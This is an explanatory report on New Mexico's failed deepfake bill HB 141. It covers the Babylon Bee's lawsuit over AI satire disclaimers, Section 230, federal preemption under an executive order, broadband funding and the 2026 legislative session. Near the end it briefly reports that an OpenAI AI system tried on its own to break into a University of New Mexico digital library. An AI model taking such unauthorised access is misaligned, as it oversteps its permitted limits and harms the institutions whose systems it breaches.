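The Babylon Bee is a conservative Christian satire site whose slogan is "Fake news you can trust". On 4 August 2026 it posted a mock travel advertisement for New Mexico that invited viewers to imagine life without the Bill of Rights. The video shows a real picture of David Thomson, a state Supreme Court justice who was on the November ballot. It then cuts to an AI-generated Thomson on a news broadcast, announcing that the court has ruled against the First and Second Amendments and any other amendment "that lets people do things".

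Thomson never said this and had not agreed to the video. The Bee refused to add the disclaimer that HB 182 requires. A week later, it sued the members of the State Ethics Commission, who enforce the law. The Babylon Bee's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says that the site has between 8,400 and 10,400 monthly users in New Mexico and plans more AI satire about the state's candidates.

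The Bee argues that the disclaimer would ruin the joke, since satire often works by fooling people for a moment. It also objects that HB 182 doesn't require intent to deceive, a likelihood that anyone will believe the content, or harm. The Bee says the law favors flattering fakes, because politicians will consent to those, and news organizations, which get exemptions or easier disclaimer rules. It says New Mexico could instead correct false content publicly, teach people to recognize it, or rely on defamation law.

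Torrez's own opinion is awkward for the state. In July 2025 he concluded that HB 182's disclaimer rule was generally constitutional but probably not when applied to satire and parody, which by definition are unlikely to mislead a reasonable person. He applied exacting scrutiny, not strict scrutiny, because HB 182 requires a disclaimer and does not stop anyone from publishing. He distinguished HB 182 from California's law on the same ground. He could not have defended HB 141's damages that way, because they would have applied to the act of sharing.

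The New Mexico State Ethics Commission replied on 21 August. In *Resolution No. 2026-12* (2026), it promised to enforce the disclaimer rules only against campaign spending, spending coordinated with a campaign, and independent spending to support or oppose a candidate or ballot question. The commission then asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. A plaintiff who sues before any enforcement must face a credible threat of it, and the resolution helps the commission argue that the Bee does not.

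The state's strongest argument on the merits is that courts usually uphold campaign disclosure rules. In 2025 the Tenth Circuit upheld another provision of the same Campaign Reporting Act that requires groups to disclose the major funders of significant election advertisements. A short factual notice on a paid political advertisement can look like a modest extension of that rule.

The Bee has two good replies to the resolution. First, the commission adopted it ten days after the suit began and could presumably repeal it. Second, it does not exempt satire. If the Bee paid to promote a satirical video opposing a candidate, the commission could still demand a disclaimer, even though the resolution cites Torrez's opinion that doing so would be unconstitutional.

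Judge David Urias had not ruled by 5 October, four weeks before the election. Farris (2026), in *Updates on significant disclosure and nondisclosure cases*, told legislators that the Bee's request for a preliminary injunction and the commission's request for dismissal were both still pending. Neither side appears to have announced a decision since. The election did not necessarily end the dispute, because the Bee also wants to mock future candidates.

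Thomson would probably have had no claim under HB 141, since few reasonable viewers would believe that a judge had abolished the First Amendment on television. But the Babylon Bee's description of satire shows a risk in the bill's test. The Bee says that its audience first takes a piece seriously and then laughs at its own gullibility. If a less absurd clip were cut from its original video and reposted alone, viewers might never realize it was a joke.

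HB 141 shared some of the other features the Bee attacks. Its definition also depended on consent, and "significantly modified" is about as vague as HB 182's "in whole or in part". Challengers could also have argued that its exemption for services that offer only television or streaming favored traditional media.

### What Section 230 protects

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. States cannot impose liability that conflicts with Section 230. The law does not protect a service from liability for content that the service created or helped develop.

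Courts have read the law broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted fake advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many abusive calls and complained to AOL, but the advertisements kept appearing. The Fourth Circuit held that AOL was immune even after he complained. It reasoned that liability after notice would push services to delete anything that anyone objected to. In 2000 the Tenth Circuit also held AOL immune, in a New Mexico case about incorrect stock prices that other companies had supplied.

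Section 230 would therefore have blocked most claims against a social network for hosting the fake picture of the coach. HB 141's protection for hosts would have added little, because it set conditions that Section 230 does not. A network that ignored the coach might have lost the state protection but kept the federal one.

The state protection would have mattered more where Section 230 is uncertain. If X's Grok assistant made the picture, X could not easily claim that someone else had provided it, though courts have not settled how the law applies to AI output. Courts also disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own expression and therefore not protected, while other appeals courts have protected recommendations. A claim that a network "materially amplified" a deepfake would have depended on which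 view New Mexico's courts adopted.

Section 230 protects users as well as platforms. In *Banaian v. Bascom* (2022), a student had altered a New Hampshire school's website to make sexual accusations against a teacher, and other students retweeted a picture of it. The state's Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected the students who only retweeted. On that reasoning, it would have protected a parent who reposted the picture of the coach, regardless of HB 141, but not the student who made the picture or someone who handed out printed copies.

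Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, and courts disagree about whether it covers a person's right to control the commercial use of their likeness. The exception would probably not have helped the coach, because HB 141's claim was based on harm, not on the commercial value of a likeness.

### The platform duties

California's AB 2655 is the best guide to how Section 230 would have affected the platform duties. It required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes and to give users a way to report them. The state argued that these deepfakes were unprotected lies that caused "specific tangible harms", Bloomberg Government reported. Judge Mendez struck the law down in August 2025, ruling that Section 230 preempted all of it, so he did not need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment.

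HB 141's takedown rule was milder because a platform could have refused a request. A duty to provide a form and answer complaints does not by itself make the platform responsible for the post. But if the attorney general had sought $15,000 a day from a platform for leaving a picture up, Section 230 would almost certainly have barred the claim, since deciding whether to remove a post is a basic publishing decision. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act can require removal because Section 230 limits state law but does not stop Congress from passing new rules.

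HB 141's display rule would have had a better chance of surviving a court challenge than AB 2655's labeling rule, because it would only have required platforms to read and show data, not to judge which posts were deceptive. Section 230 also does not cover information that the platform itself provides, such as its own name and the posting date. A platform could still have argued that choosing what appears next to a post is part of publishing it.

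The ban on stripping provenance data is harder to assess. The *Zeran* court listed altering content among a publisher's traditional functions, and removing metadata alters a file. The state answers that the ban concerns the platform's own software and applies equally to a fake of the coach and a picture of an empty valley. That answer works for a fixed state penalty, but it would fail if the coach sued over stripped provenance data and claimed $1,000 for every view of the deepfake, because that lawsuit would really be about the harm done by another person's post.

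### The safest and most exposed clauses

| Clause | Main legal risk | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marker on cameras | Compelled speech | Safe, because owners can switch it off |
| Optional visible label | Compelled speech | Safe |
| Hidden marker on AI content | Compelled speech | Probably safe, apart from the durability rule |
| Display of provenance data | Compelled speech and Section 230 | Uncertain, but defensible |
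| Ban on stripping data | Section 230 | Defensible against state penalties, weak in suits over a deepfake |
| Takedown form and response | Section 230 | Defensible if platforms can refuse |
| Suits against people who make and post fakes | First Amendment | Strong for knowing lies that cause real harm, weak for honest mistakes |
| Suits against platforms and users who reshare | Section 230 | Mostly blocked |
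| $1,000 per view without proof of loss | First Amendment, besides the due process limits | Very exposed |

If a court had blocked the lawsuits the bill allowed, its technical rules might still have survived. The bill had no clause on keeping the valid parts if others were struck down, but New Mexico's courts can still keep them if they work on their own and the legislature would have wanted them without the rest. The rules on markers and detection tools could work without the right to sue.

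The legislature could also have fixed much of the liability section while keeping its purpose, by requiring proof of fault regarding the truth and limiting damages to actual harm unless the plaintiff proved actual malice. Under those rules, a student who invented the picture of the coach would still have been liable. The legislature could not have made platforms liable for hosting the picture, because only Congress can narrow Section 230.

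## Could the federal government stop New Mexico from enforcing such a law?

President Trump could not have canceled HB 141 with an executive order, but his administration could have asked a court to block it or withheld federal money from New Mexico for passing it. Congress can override, or "preempt", state AI laws, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a general law doing so.

### Executive Order 14365

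Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five weeks before Torrez and Serrato announced their bill. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. Until one exists, it directs federal officials to act against state laws that conflict with that policy:

- The US attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose sole job is to challenge such laws in court.
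- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a review identifying "onerous" state AI laws.
- States with laws on that list would lose part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the FTC's ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

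The order does not define "onerous", but it required the Commerce Department to list at least two kinds of law. The first is a law that makes AI models alter truthful outputs. HB 141 would not have done that, because a hidden marker adds facts to a picture without making it less accurate. HB 141 came closer to the second kind, a law that "may compel" AI developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, because its marking rules were compulsory disclosures. Most of these rules would probably have survived a First Amendment challenge, but the word "may" arguably let the department list a law even if its constitutionality was only in doubt.

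The provisions for lawsuits against people who spread deepfakes and for an extra year in prison are harder to describe as burdens on AI developers. But they would have been part of the same act, and the order lets the department list a whole law without distinguishing between its clauses.

### The child safety exception

The order asked two White House advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. Only this part of the order made exceptions for particular subjects. The advisers could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on AI data centers, or rules on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The order allowed for other exceptions.

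The child safety exception would have covered only part of HB 141. The bill's sponsors used the Gallagher case to promote it and had the support of Mothers Against Media Addiction, but its rules protected both adults and children. A federal law with this exception might have let New Mexico enforce the bill against sexual images of children but not against the fake picture of the coach. New Mexico could have reduced that risk by putting the protections for children in a separate bill.

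The exception also does not limit the task force's lawsuits or the grant conditions. The Justice Department has since opposed a Minnesota law that the state defends partly as a way to stop AI-made sexual images of children.

### The broadband money

The money at risk comes from the federal Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion fund created in 2021. States use it mainly to build internet networks. The order's broadband condition applies to the money left for other purposes, known as non-deployment funds. At federal listening sessions in the spring, participants discussed spending this money on digital literacy, devices and cheaper service, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

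Brulotte's analysis of HB 141 for the state broadband office, dated 28 January, put New Mexico's total award at $675 million, including $293 million for non-deployment projects. Eleven days earlier, Brulotte's analysis of Representative Chandler's AI transparency bill said the office expected "at least $243 million", which is consistent with the $293 million figure. In August the office's director gave the figure as $280 million, or about $133 per New Mexican, in a presentation to legislators (Lopez (2026), *Policy Approaches and Risk Management for Artificial Intelligence*).

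The order only tells agencies to decide whether they may bar states that receive discretionary federal grants from enforcing any AI law the government has identified. Brulotte's analysis overstates the order by describing this condition as mandatory. If an agency did impose it, a state that already had a conflicting law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

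Under HB 141, Torrez could have promised not to seek the $15,000 penalties, but that would not have stopped the coach from suing the student who posted the picture, or someone else from suing an AI company. A federal agency might have refused to sign such an agreement unless the legislature also suspended the private lawsuits.

The broadband condition is harsher because it offers no such agreement. A state with a listed law is ineligible for the non-deployment money even if it never enforces the law. But the order applies this condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and New Mexico could have argued that federal law does not allow it at all. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, made that case at a June hearing, saying that Congress had not made broadband funding depend on whether a state regulates AI, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband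 funds still on hold* (2026).

The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, which helps Matsui's argument. Arielle Roth, who heads the agency that runs BEAD, told Matsui that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship". Even if the two subjects are connected, that does not mean Congress authorized the condition. New Mexico would have had a good case, though it might have waited years for the money while the courts decided.

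### Torrez's view of federal power

Torrez said in January that the Constitution empowers New Mexico to protect its citizens, and that the federal government can preempt a state only if Congress passes a law that explicitly does so. He hoped the administration would consider the substance of HB 141 before acting against it, but said his office was ready for any legal challenge. He also pointed out that some very conservative states were resisting the administration on AI, The Daily Lobo reported.

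He had also joined a May 2025 letter from attorneys general opposing a ten-year ban on state AI laws. House Republicans had put the ban in a budget bill, with an exception for state laws that made AI easier to deploy. According to Route Fifty, the letter listed deepfakes that mislead voters and consumers among the harms that states had acted against and Congress had not. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban.

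Torrez was right about the executive order itself. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, but a president cannot override state law by instructing federal officials. If New Mexico had sued an AI company under HB 141, the company could not have defended itself by citing the order.

But his description of preemption was too narrow. A federal statute can displace a conflicting state law without mentioning it, and so can a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make. The FCC's disclosure standard would be an attempt to displace state law by regulation. It would be vulnerable in court because Congress gave the FCC authority over communications, and it is doubtful that this authority extends to AI models.

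The task force could also have sued without a new federal rule, by relying on Section 230 or arguing that HB 141 violated the Constitution. The order mentions laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. HB 141 was open to that argument because its marking rule was not limited to New Mexico. An AI service in California would have had to mark a picture made by a user in Texas, even if nobody in New Mexico ever saw it.

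The Tenth Circuit used this reasoning against New Mexico in *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999), when it upheld an order blocking a state law against sending minors harmful sexual material by computer, partly because the law reached conduct wholly outside the state. The argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. New Mexico could also have argued that AI companies already had to mark pictures for California, and that they could mostly have satisfied both states by following the stricter rule.

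Even a weak federal case can discourage legislators, because the state has to pay to defend the law and may lose grants in the meantime. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and AI risks, predicted in December 2025 that the order could have a "chilling effect" on states. Torrez argues that he would win in court, but a win would not fully resolve that concern.

### The Justice Department in Minnesota

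The Minnesota case suggests how the administration might have treated HB 141, because it also concerns deepfakes. Minnesota's law prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic nude images of identifiable people from photographs that did not show them nude. Platforms face fines of up to $500,000 per violation, according to *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026). xAI sued on 29 July 2026, three days before the law took effect.

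In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government argue in a case without joining it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the filing invoked Trump's order. The department objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate body part was broader than the federal one and could cover an AI-made picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned states against "excessive measures" that harm national and economic security.

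Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's law on 4 September. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to seek emergency relief, and that the balance of harms strongly favored the state. He left the First Amendment question for later. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit disagreed and put the law on hold while the lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

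It is hard to know how much the Justice Department contributed to that result. xAI had its own lawyers and free speech argument, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota also thought some of the law's wording went too far. The hold does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

The case shows that the administration will oppose a state deepfake law even when the subject is fake nudes. HB 141 might have attracted less opposition because it would not have banned any AI tool. But the department's complaint that Minnesota went further than federal law would also have applied to HB 141, because it covered many deepfakes that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act does not.

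In November the Justice Department created another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. Its job is different from that of the litigation task force, which challenges state laws.

### Grant decisions since the order

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), Roth's agency within the Commerce Department, missed the March deadline for its notice on broadband money and state AI laws. On 30 June Roth told Congress that the agency had made "no final decision". On 3 September NTIA said it would spend some of the remaining money, about $21 billion, on another round of network construction and address other uses in later guidance. The next day it said this guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance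 Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

At the end of September, six senators from both parties were still pressing for the guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). New Mexico was therefore still waiting for its $280 million seven months after HB 141 died, though the bill's failure may have protected the state's claim to the money.

A dispute in California shows that the administration is willing to use broadband grants against state rules that don't concern AI. California accepted its BEAD funding in November but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law, which requires internet providers to treat traffic equally, and its rules on which companies must offer service to everyone (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*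 (2026) reports that the agency did not give way, and that advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse the $1.4 billion because they feared losing such rules. New Mexico could face a similar choice if it passes an AI law that the Commerce Department dislikes.

Colorado has replaced its ban on "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that Trump's order singled out, with a 2026 act on automated decisions. The timing is consistent with federal pressure but does not prove that the order caused the change. In July, a federal proposal against state AI laws still focused on the repealed Colorado act, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC issued a policy statement in June on state laws that require changes to accurate AI outputs, but it would have had little reason to object to HB 141's markers.

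### Preemption bills in Congress

Lopez told New Mexico legislators in August that Congress had passed "no preemption… yet". By September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. They do not all favor preemption: Matsui is cosponsoring a bill to repeal Trump's order. The main preemption proposals differ in how much state law they would displace:

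| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Likely effect on a law like HB 141 |
|---|---|---|
| House budget clause, May 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Would probably have blocked the duties of AI companies |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | Probably small |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Depends on the final wording |

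Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the June draft (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In return for the three-year freeze, the draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) calls the draft the Great American AI Act and reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Labor unions and consumer advocates also objected.

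Most of HB 141 would probably have survived that freeze. Its marking duty fell on companies that run consumer services, and a company can add a watermark after its model makes a picture, without changing how it develops the model. The bill's rules for cameras and platforms, and its provision for suing people who spread deepfakes, had even less to do with model development. California's act is more vulnerable to the freeze because it puts the marking duty on developers. If the freeze displaced that act, New Mexicans would lose the markers it now requires on pictures they make with large AI services.

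The Senate draft could reach further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Its effect on HB 141 would depend on whether "AI laws" included rules about what people do with AI-made pictures, or only rules for the companies that make the models.

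Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but preemption is still possible. Trahan's draft shows that some Democrats will accept it in exchange for federal safety rules. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect different state laws to remain in place but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). A federal standard could set minimum rules and let New Mexico add stricter ones, or it could replace state rules altogether.

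## Why did the bill fail in February 2026, and what has happened since?

HB 141 probably failed because Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham never put it on the agenda of the legislature's 30-day session. It appears to have died without a committee hearing or a vote. Torrez has since backed other measures on AI, but it is unclear whether the deepfake provisions will return in 2027.

### The 30-day session

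New Mexico's legislature meets for 60 days in odd-numbered years and 30 days in even-numbered ones. The state constitution lets legislators take up any subject in the long session but limits the short one to three kinds of bill:

- budget, spending and tax bills;
- bills on subjects that the governor adds by special message;
- bills from the previous regular session that the governor vetoed.

A bill that fits one of these categories is "germane". HB 141 was not a budget bill, and HB 401 had died in committee, so the governor had never vetoed it. HB 141 therefore needed a message from her to be germane.

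The limit has a practical purpose, since legislators have only 30 days to agree on a state budget. In 2026 they passed the $33.4 billion budget on 18 February, one day before they had to adjourn, according to Stateside's *2026 New Mexico Legislative Session Wrap Up* (2026). But the limit also lets a governor stop most other bills without vetoing them or giving a reason.

Some legislators want to end that power. During the session, the House approved a proposal to let short sessions cover any subject, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Latest from the New Mexico Legislature* (2026). "We should control our own agendas," said Representative Matthew McQueen, a Democrat. The change also needed approval from the Senate and then from voters in November, which would have been too late for HB 141. It is unclear whether the Senate voted on it.

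### How a message rescues a bill

In the House, the Speaker rules on whether a bill is germane. If it is not, the bill goes to the House Rules and Order of Business Committee, where it normally stays unless the governor sends a message.

The Speaker can reverse a ruling that a bill is not germane within a day, as happened with House Bill 25, on access to guns for adults with juvenile firearm records. The New Mexico Sentencing Commission (2026), a state body that follows criminal justice bills, recorded each step. On 21 January the Speaker ruled the bill not germane and the House sent it to the rules committee. The next day, after a message from the governor, the Speaker ruled it germane, and the House moved it from there to the Consumer and Public Affairs Committee, which could hold a hearing on it.

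House Bill 146 is an even closer comparison because its sponsor introduced it on 22 January, the same day as HB 141. It proposed longer prison terms for felons caught with guns. It also went to the rules committee, and a message allowed it to proceed on 27 January.

The governor rescued at least 13 House bills this way, one as late as 5 February. Two Republicans sponsored 12 of the 13, so the governor, a Democrat, was willing to help the other party's bills. Several increased prison sentences, as HB 141 would have done. Another, House Bill 58, extended a law on threatening and harassing phone calls to text messages and social media. These examples come from a list of criminal justice bills, so they do not show how she treated other subjects, but they suggest that HB 141's extra year in prison was not an obstacle in itself.

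### HB 141's short history

Torrez and Serrato had both spoken to the governor by January and were optimistic that she would issue a message allowing the bill to be considered in the session, KUNM reported. But the station called her agreement the biggest hurdle for all the AI bills. The Daily Lobo reported that legislators would vote on HB 141.

Serrato introduced the bill on the third day of the session. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, lists the bill's last action as "Not Printed" on 22 January and marks it dead on 19 February, when the legislature adjourned. The House usually uses "Not Printed" for a bill that is waiting in the rules committee. The text was still available, and state agencies were analyzing it. Clack dated the IT department's analysis 27 January, and Brulotte finished the broadband office's on 28 January.

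Another tracker, LegiList, appears to give an earlier date for the bill's failure. Its *Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026) lists HB 141 only as "introduced", but its separate page for the bill has the entry "Action Postponed Indefinitely" under 22 January. The legislature uses that phrase for bills that lapse when it adjourns, so LegiList probably attached it to the last date it had. BillTrack50's date of 19 February is more likely to be right.

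Neither tracker shows a message from the governor for HB 141. This is good evidence that she did not send one, because in all 13 rescues the House sent the bill to a new committee on the same day that the Speaker ruled it germane. Such a referral would have replaced "Not Printed" as HB 141's last action.

The numbering of the governor's messages does not show how many subjects she added, because she also used messages to explain decisions on bills that had already passed. For example, three weeks after the session ended, she set out her reservations about a spending bill in the New Mexico Governor's Office's *House Executive Message No. 99* (2026).

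The lack of a message is therefore inferred from the bill's history, and the governor's reasons are even less certain. She does not appear to have explained why she left HB 141 out. She may have worried about the federal broadband money that Brulotte's analysis described as at risk, or about enforcement, which had concerned her when she signed the 2024 election law. She may also have wanted to use the short session for other priorities. Education was one of them, and the day before adjournment she said she wanted legislators to be "more serious about crime", Stateside reported.

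Late filing is a weaker explanation. The Albuquerque Journal reported that HB 141 had not been filed by 15 January, five days before the session began. But Representative Christine Chandler's AI transparency bill, filed on 5 January, advanced no further than HB 141.

Legislators never had the chance to vote on HB 141, so its failure doesn't show that they opposed it. Most proposals failed that year. Members introduced 686 bills and 126 resolutions, and the legislature passed 127 of them, or about 16%.

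### The other AI bills

Chandler's two bills, HB 22 and HB 28, died on the same day as HB 141, according to Ungovr.

HB 22 would have made it a crime to distribute a sexual deepfake, or threaten to, with the intent to harass, intimidate or humiliate someone or to cause certain other harms. Victims could also have sued. HB 22 required intent, a stricter test than HB 141's recklessness, but it would have helped some people whom HB 141 left out. A student who received a threat to post a fake nude could have sued before anyone posted it. The Sentencing Commission's summary also does not mention a requirement that viewers believe the image is real, so a caption reading "made with AI" might not have protected the person who shared it.

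The Speaker ruled both HB 22 and HB 25 not germane on 21 January. The governor revived HB 25 the next day, but HB 22 was still in the rules committee on 11 February, with eight days left in the session.

HB 28 would have regulated companies that use AI to make important decisions about people. According to LegiPlex's *New Mexico House Bill HB28* (2026), these companies would have had to tell consumers about the use of AI, let them correct inaccurate data, and let them appeal unfavorable decisions. For example, someone refused a loan because an AI system had the wrong income figure could have asked for a correction and a new decision.

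HB 28 was a shorter version of Chandler's 2025 bill, which had 15 sections and included rules against discrimination. KANW reported that Chandler blamed large technology companies for the 2025 bill's defeat. There is no similar evidence that lobbying stopped HB 28. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026) lists HB 28 as "Not Printed" and "Action Postponed Indefinitely", both dated 21 January, the same two entries that the trackers show for HB 141.

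| Bill | Subject | Introduced | Governor's message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 25 | Guns and juvenile records | 21 January | 22 January | Moved to another committee |
| HB 146 | Felons with guns | 22 January | 27 January | Moved to another committee |
| HB 22 | Sexual deepfakes | 21 January | None by 11 February | Died 19 February |
| HB 28 | AI in important decisions | 21 January | None found | Died 19 February |
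| HB 141 | Deepfakes and hidden markers | 22 January | None found | Died 19 February |

A fourth proposal, Senator Heather Berghmans' Artificial Intelligence Government Use Act, also failed, and the legislature passed no AI legislation in 2026. Three House bills of very different length and content all stopped at the same stage, which supports the view that HB 141 failed because of the session's agenda rather than its drafting.

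Chandler has said that AI will remain a priority. In August, Lopez's presentation to legislators still used HB 28's definition of AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That wording closely follows the definition from the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 38 developed economies. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, the Virginia legislator, had recommended that definition to New Mexico at the December 2025 summit.

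### New proposals in September and October

In late September, leading New Mexico Democrats proposed bills on social media and consumer protection for the next session. The bills would raise penalties for consumer protection violations and restrict addictive or exploitative tactics, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *High-level New Mexico Democrats push for new social media protection bills* (2026). Davis (2026) reported in *NM Dems propose greater child and consumer protections* that the announcement came as another trial against Meta was ending.

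Higher penalties could achieve part of HB 141's purpose by putting more pressure on companies that mislead customers about their AI products. They would do little for people shown in deepfakes and would not require hidden markers.

The next proposal followed an attempt to hack into a digital library at the University of New Mexico (UNM). An AI system at OpenAI made the attempt, one of at least four in 2026 on government and university websites around the world, according to KUNM's *UNM is first known public target of rogue OpenAI hacking attempt* (2026). About a week later, Torrez and a Santa Fe lawmaker responded by proposing AI safety measures, as Searchlight New Mexico's *AG, Santa Fe lawmaker pitch AI safety measures after UNM breach* (2026) reported on 2 October. The headline calls the incident a breach, but the article's summary describes an attempt to access a restricted record.

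The lawmaker may have been Serrato, but other legislators also represent Santa Fe. It is also unclear whether the measures include any of HB 141's deepfake provisions.

HB 141 would not have addressed the UNM incident. Its technical rules covered marking content, and its extra year in prison applied to people convicted of felonies, not to a company whose system had acted without instructions. The closest provision would have stopped defendants from arguing that an AI system had "acted autonomously". It covered lawsuits over deepfakes, but legislators could adapt the idea for a law on AI systems that break into computers.

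### Prospects for 2027

The next session opens on 19 January 2027 (Johnson, 2026, *NM Senate majority leader discusses proposed upcoming data center legislation*). It will last 60 days, so a deepfake bill will not need a governor's message. HB 141 does not carry over, so a legislator would have to introduce its provisions again in a new bill.

Torrez will still be attorney general and can propose one. In July 2025, most members of the legislature's science and technology committee also pledged to work on an AI plan for this session. But the longer session does not guarantee a vote in either chamber. HB 401 and Chandler's first AI bill both failed in the 60-day session of 2025, when neither needed the governor's permission.

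A deepfake bill will also have to compete with data centers for legislators' attention. Legislators are drafting a moratorium on data centers and have been debating how long it should last and what rules should follow it, according to *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (Gentin and Bates, 2026). Linda Trujillo, the Senate's new Democratic majority leader, will lead its agenda. The data center debate could make legislators more interested in regulating AI generally, but it raises different questions from deepfakes and could take up much of the available time.

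New Mexico will also have a new governor, because term limits prevented Lujan Grisham from running again. Democrats won every statewide race in November, so her successor will be a Democrat. Early in 2026, former US interior secretary Deb Haaland led the Democratic primary polls by about 20 percentage points. The incoming governor's position on deepfake legislation is unclear.

Unlike in 2026, legislators will be able to debate and pass a deepfake bill without the governor's approval, but the governor can still veto it. A bill passed in the last days of a session also dies if the governor does not sign it within 20 days of adjournment.
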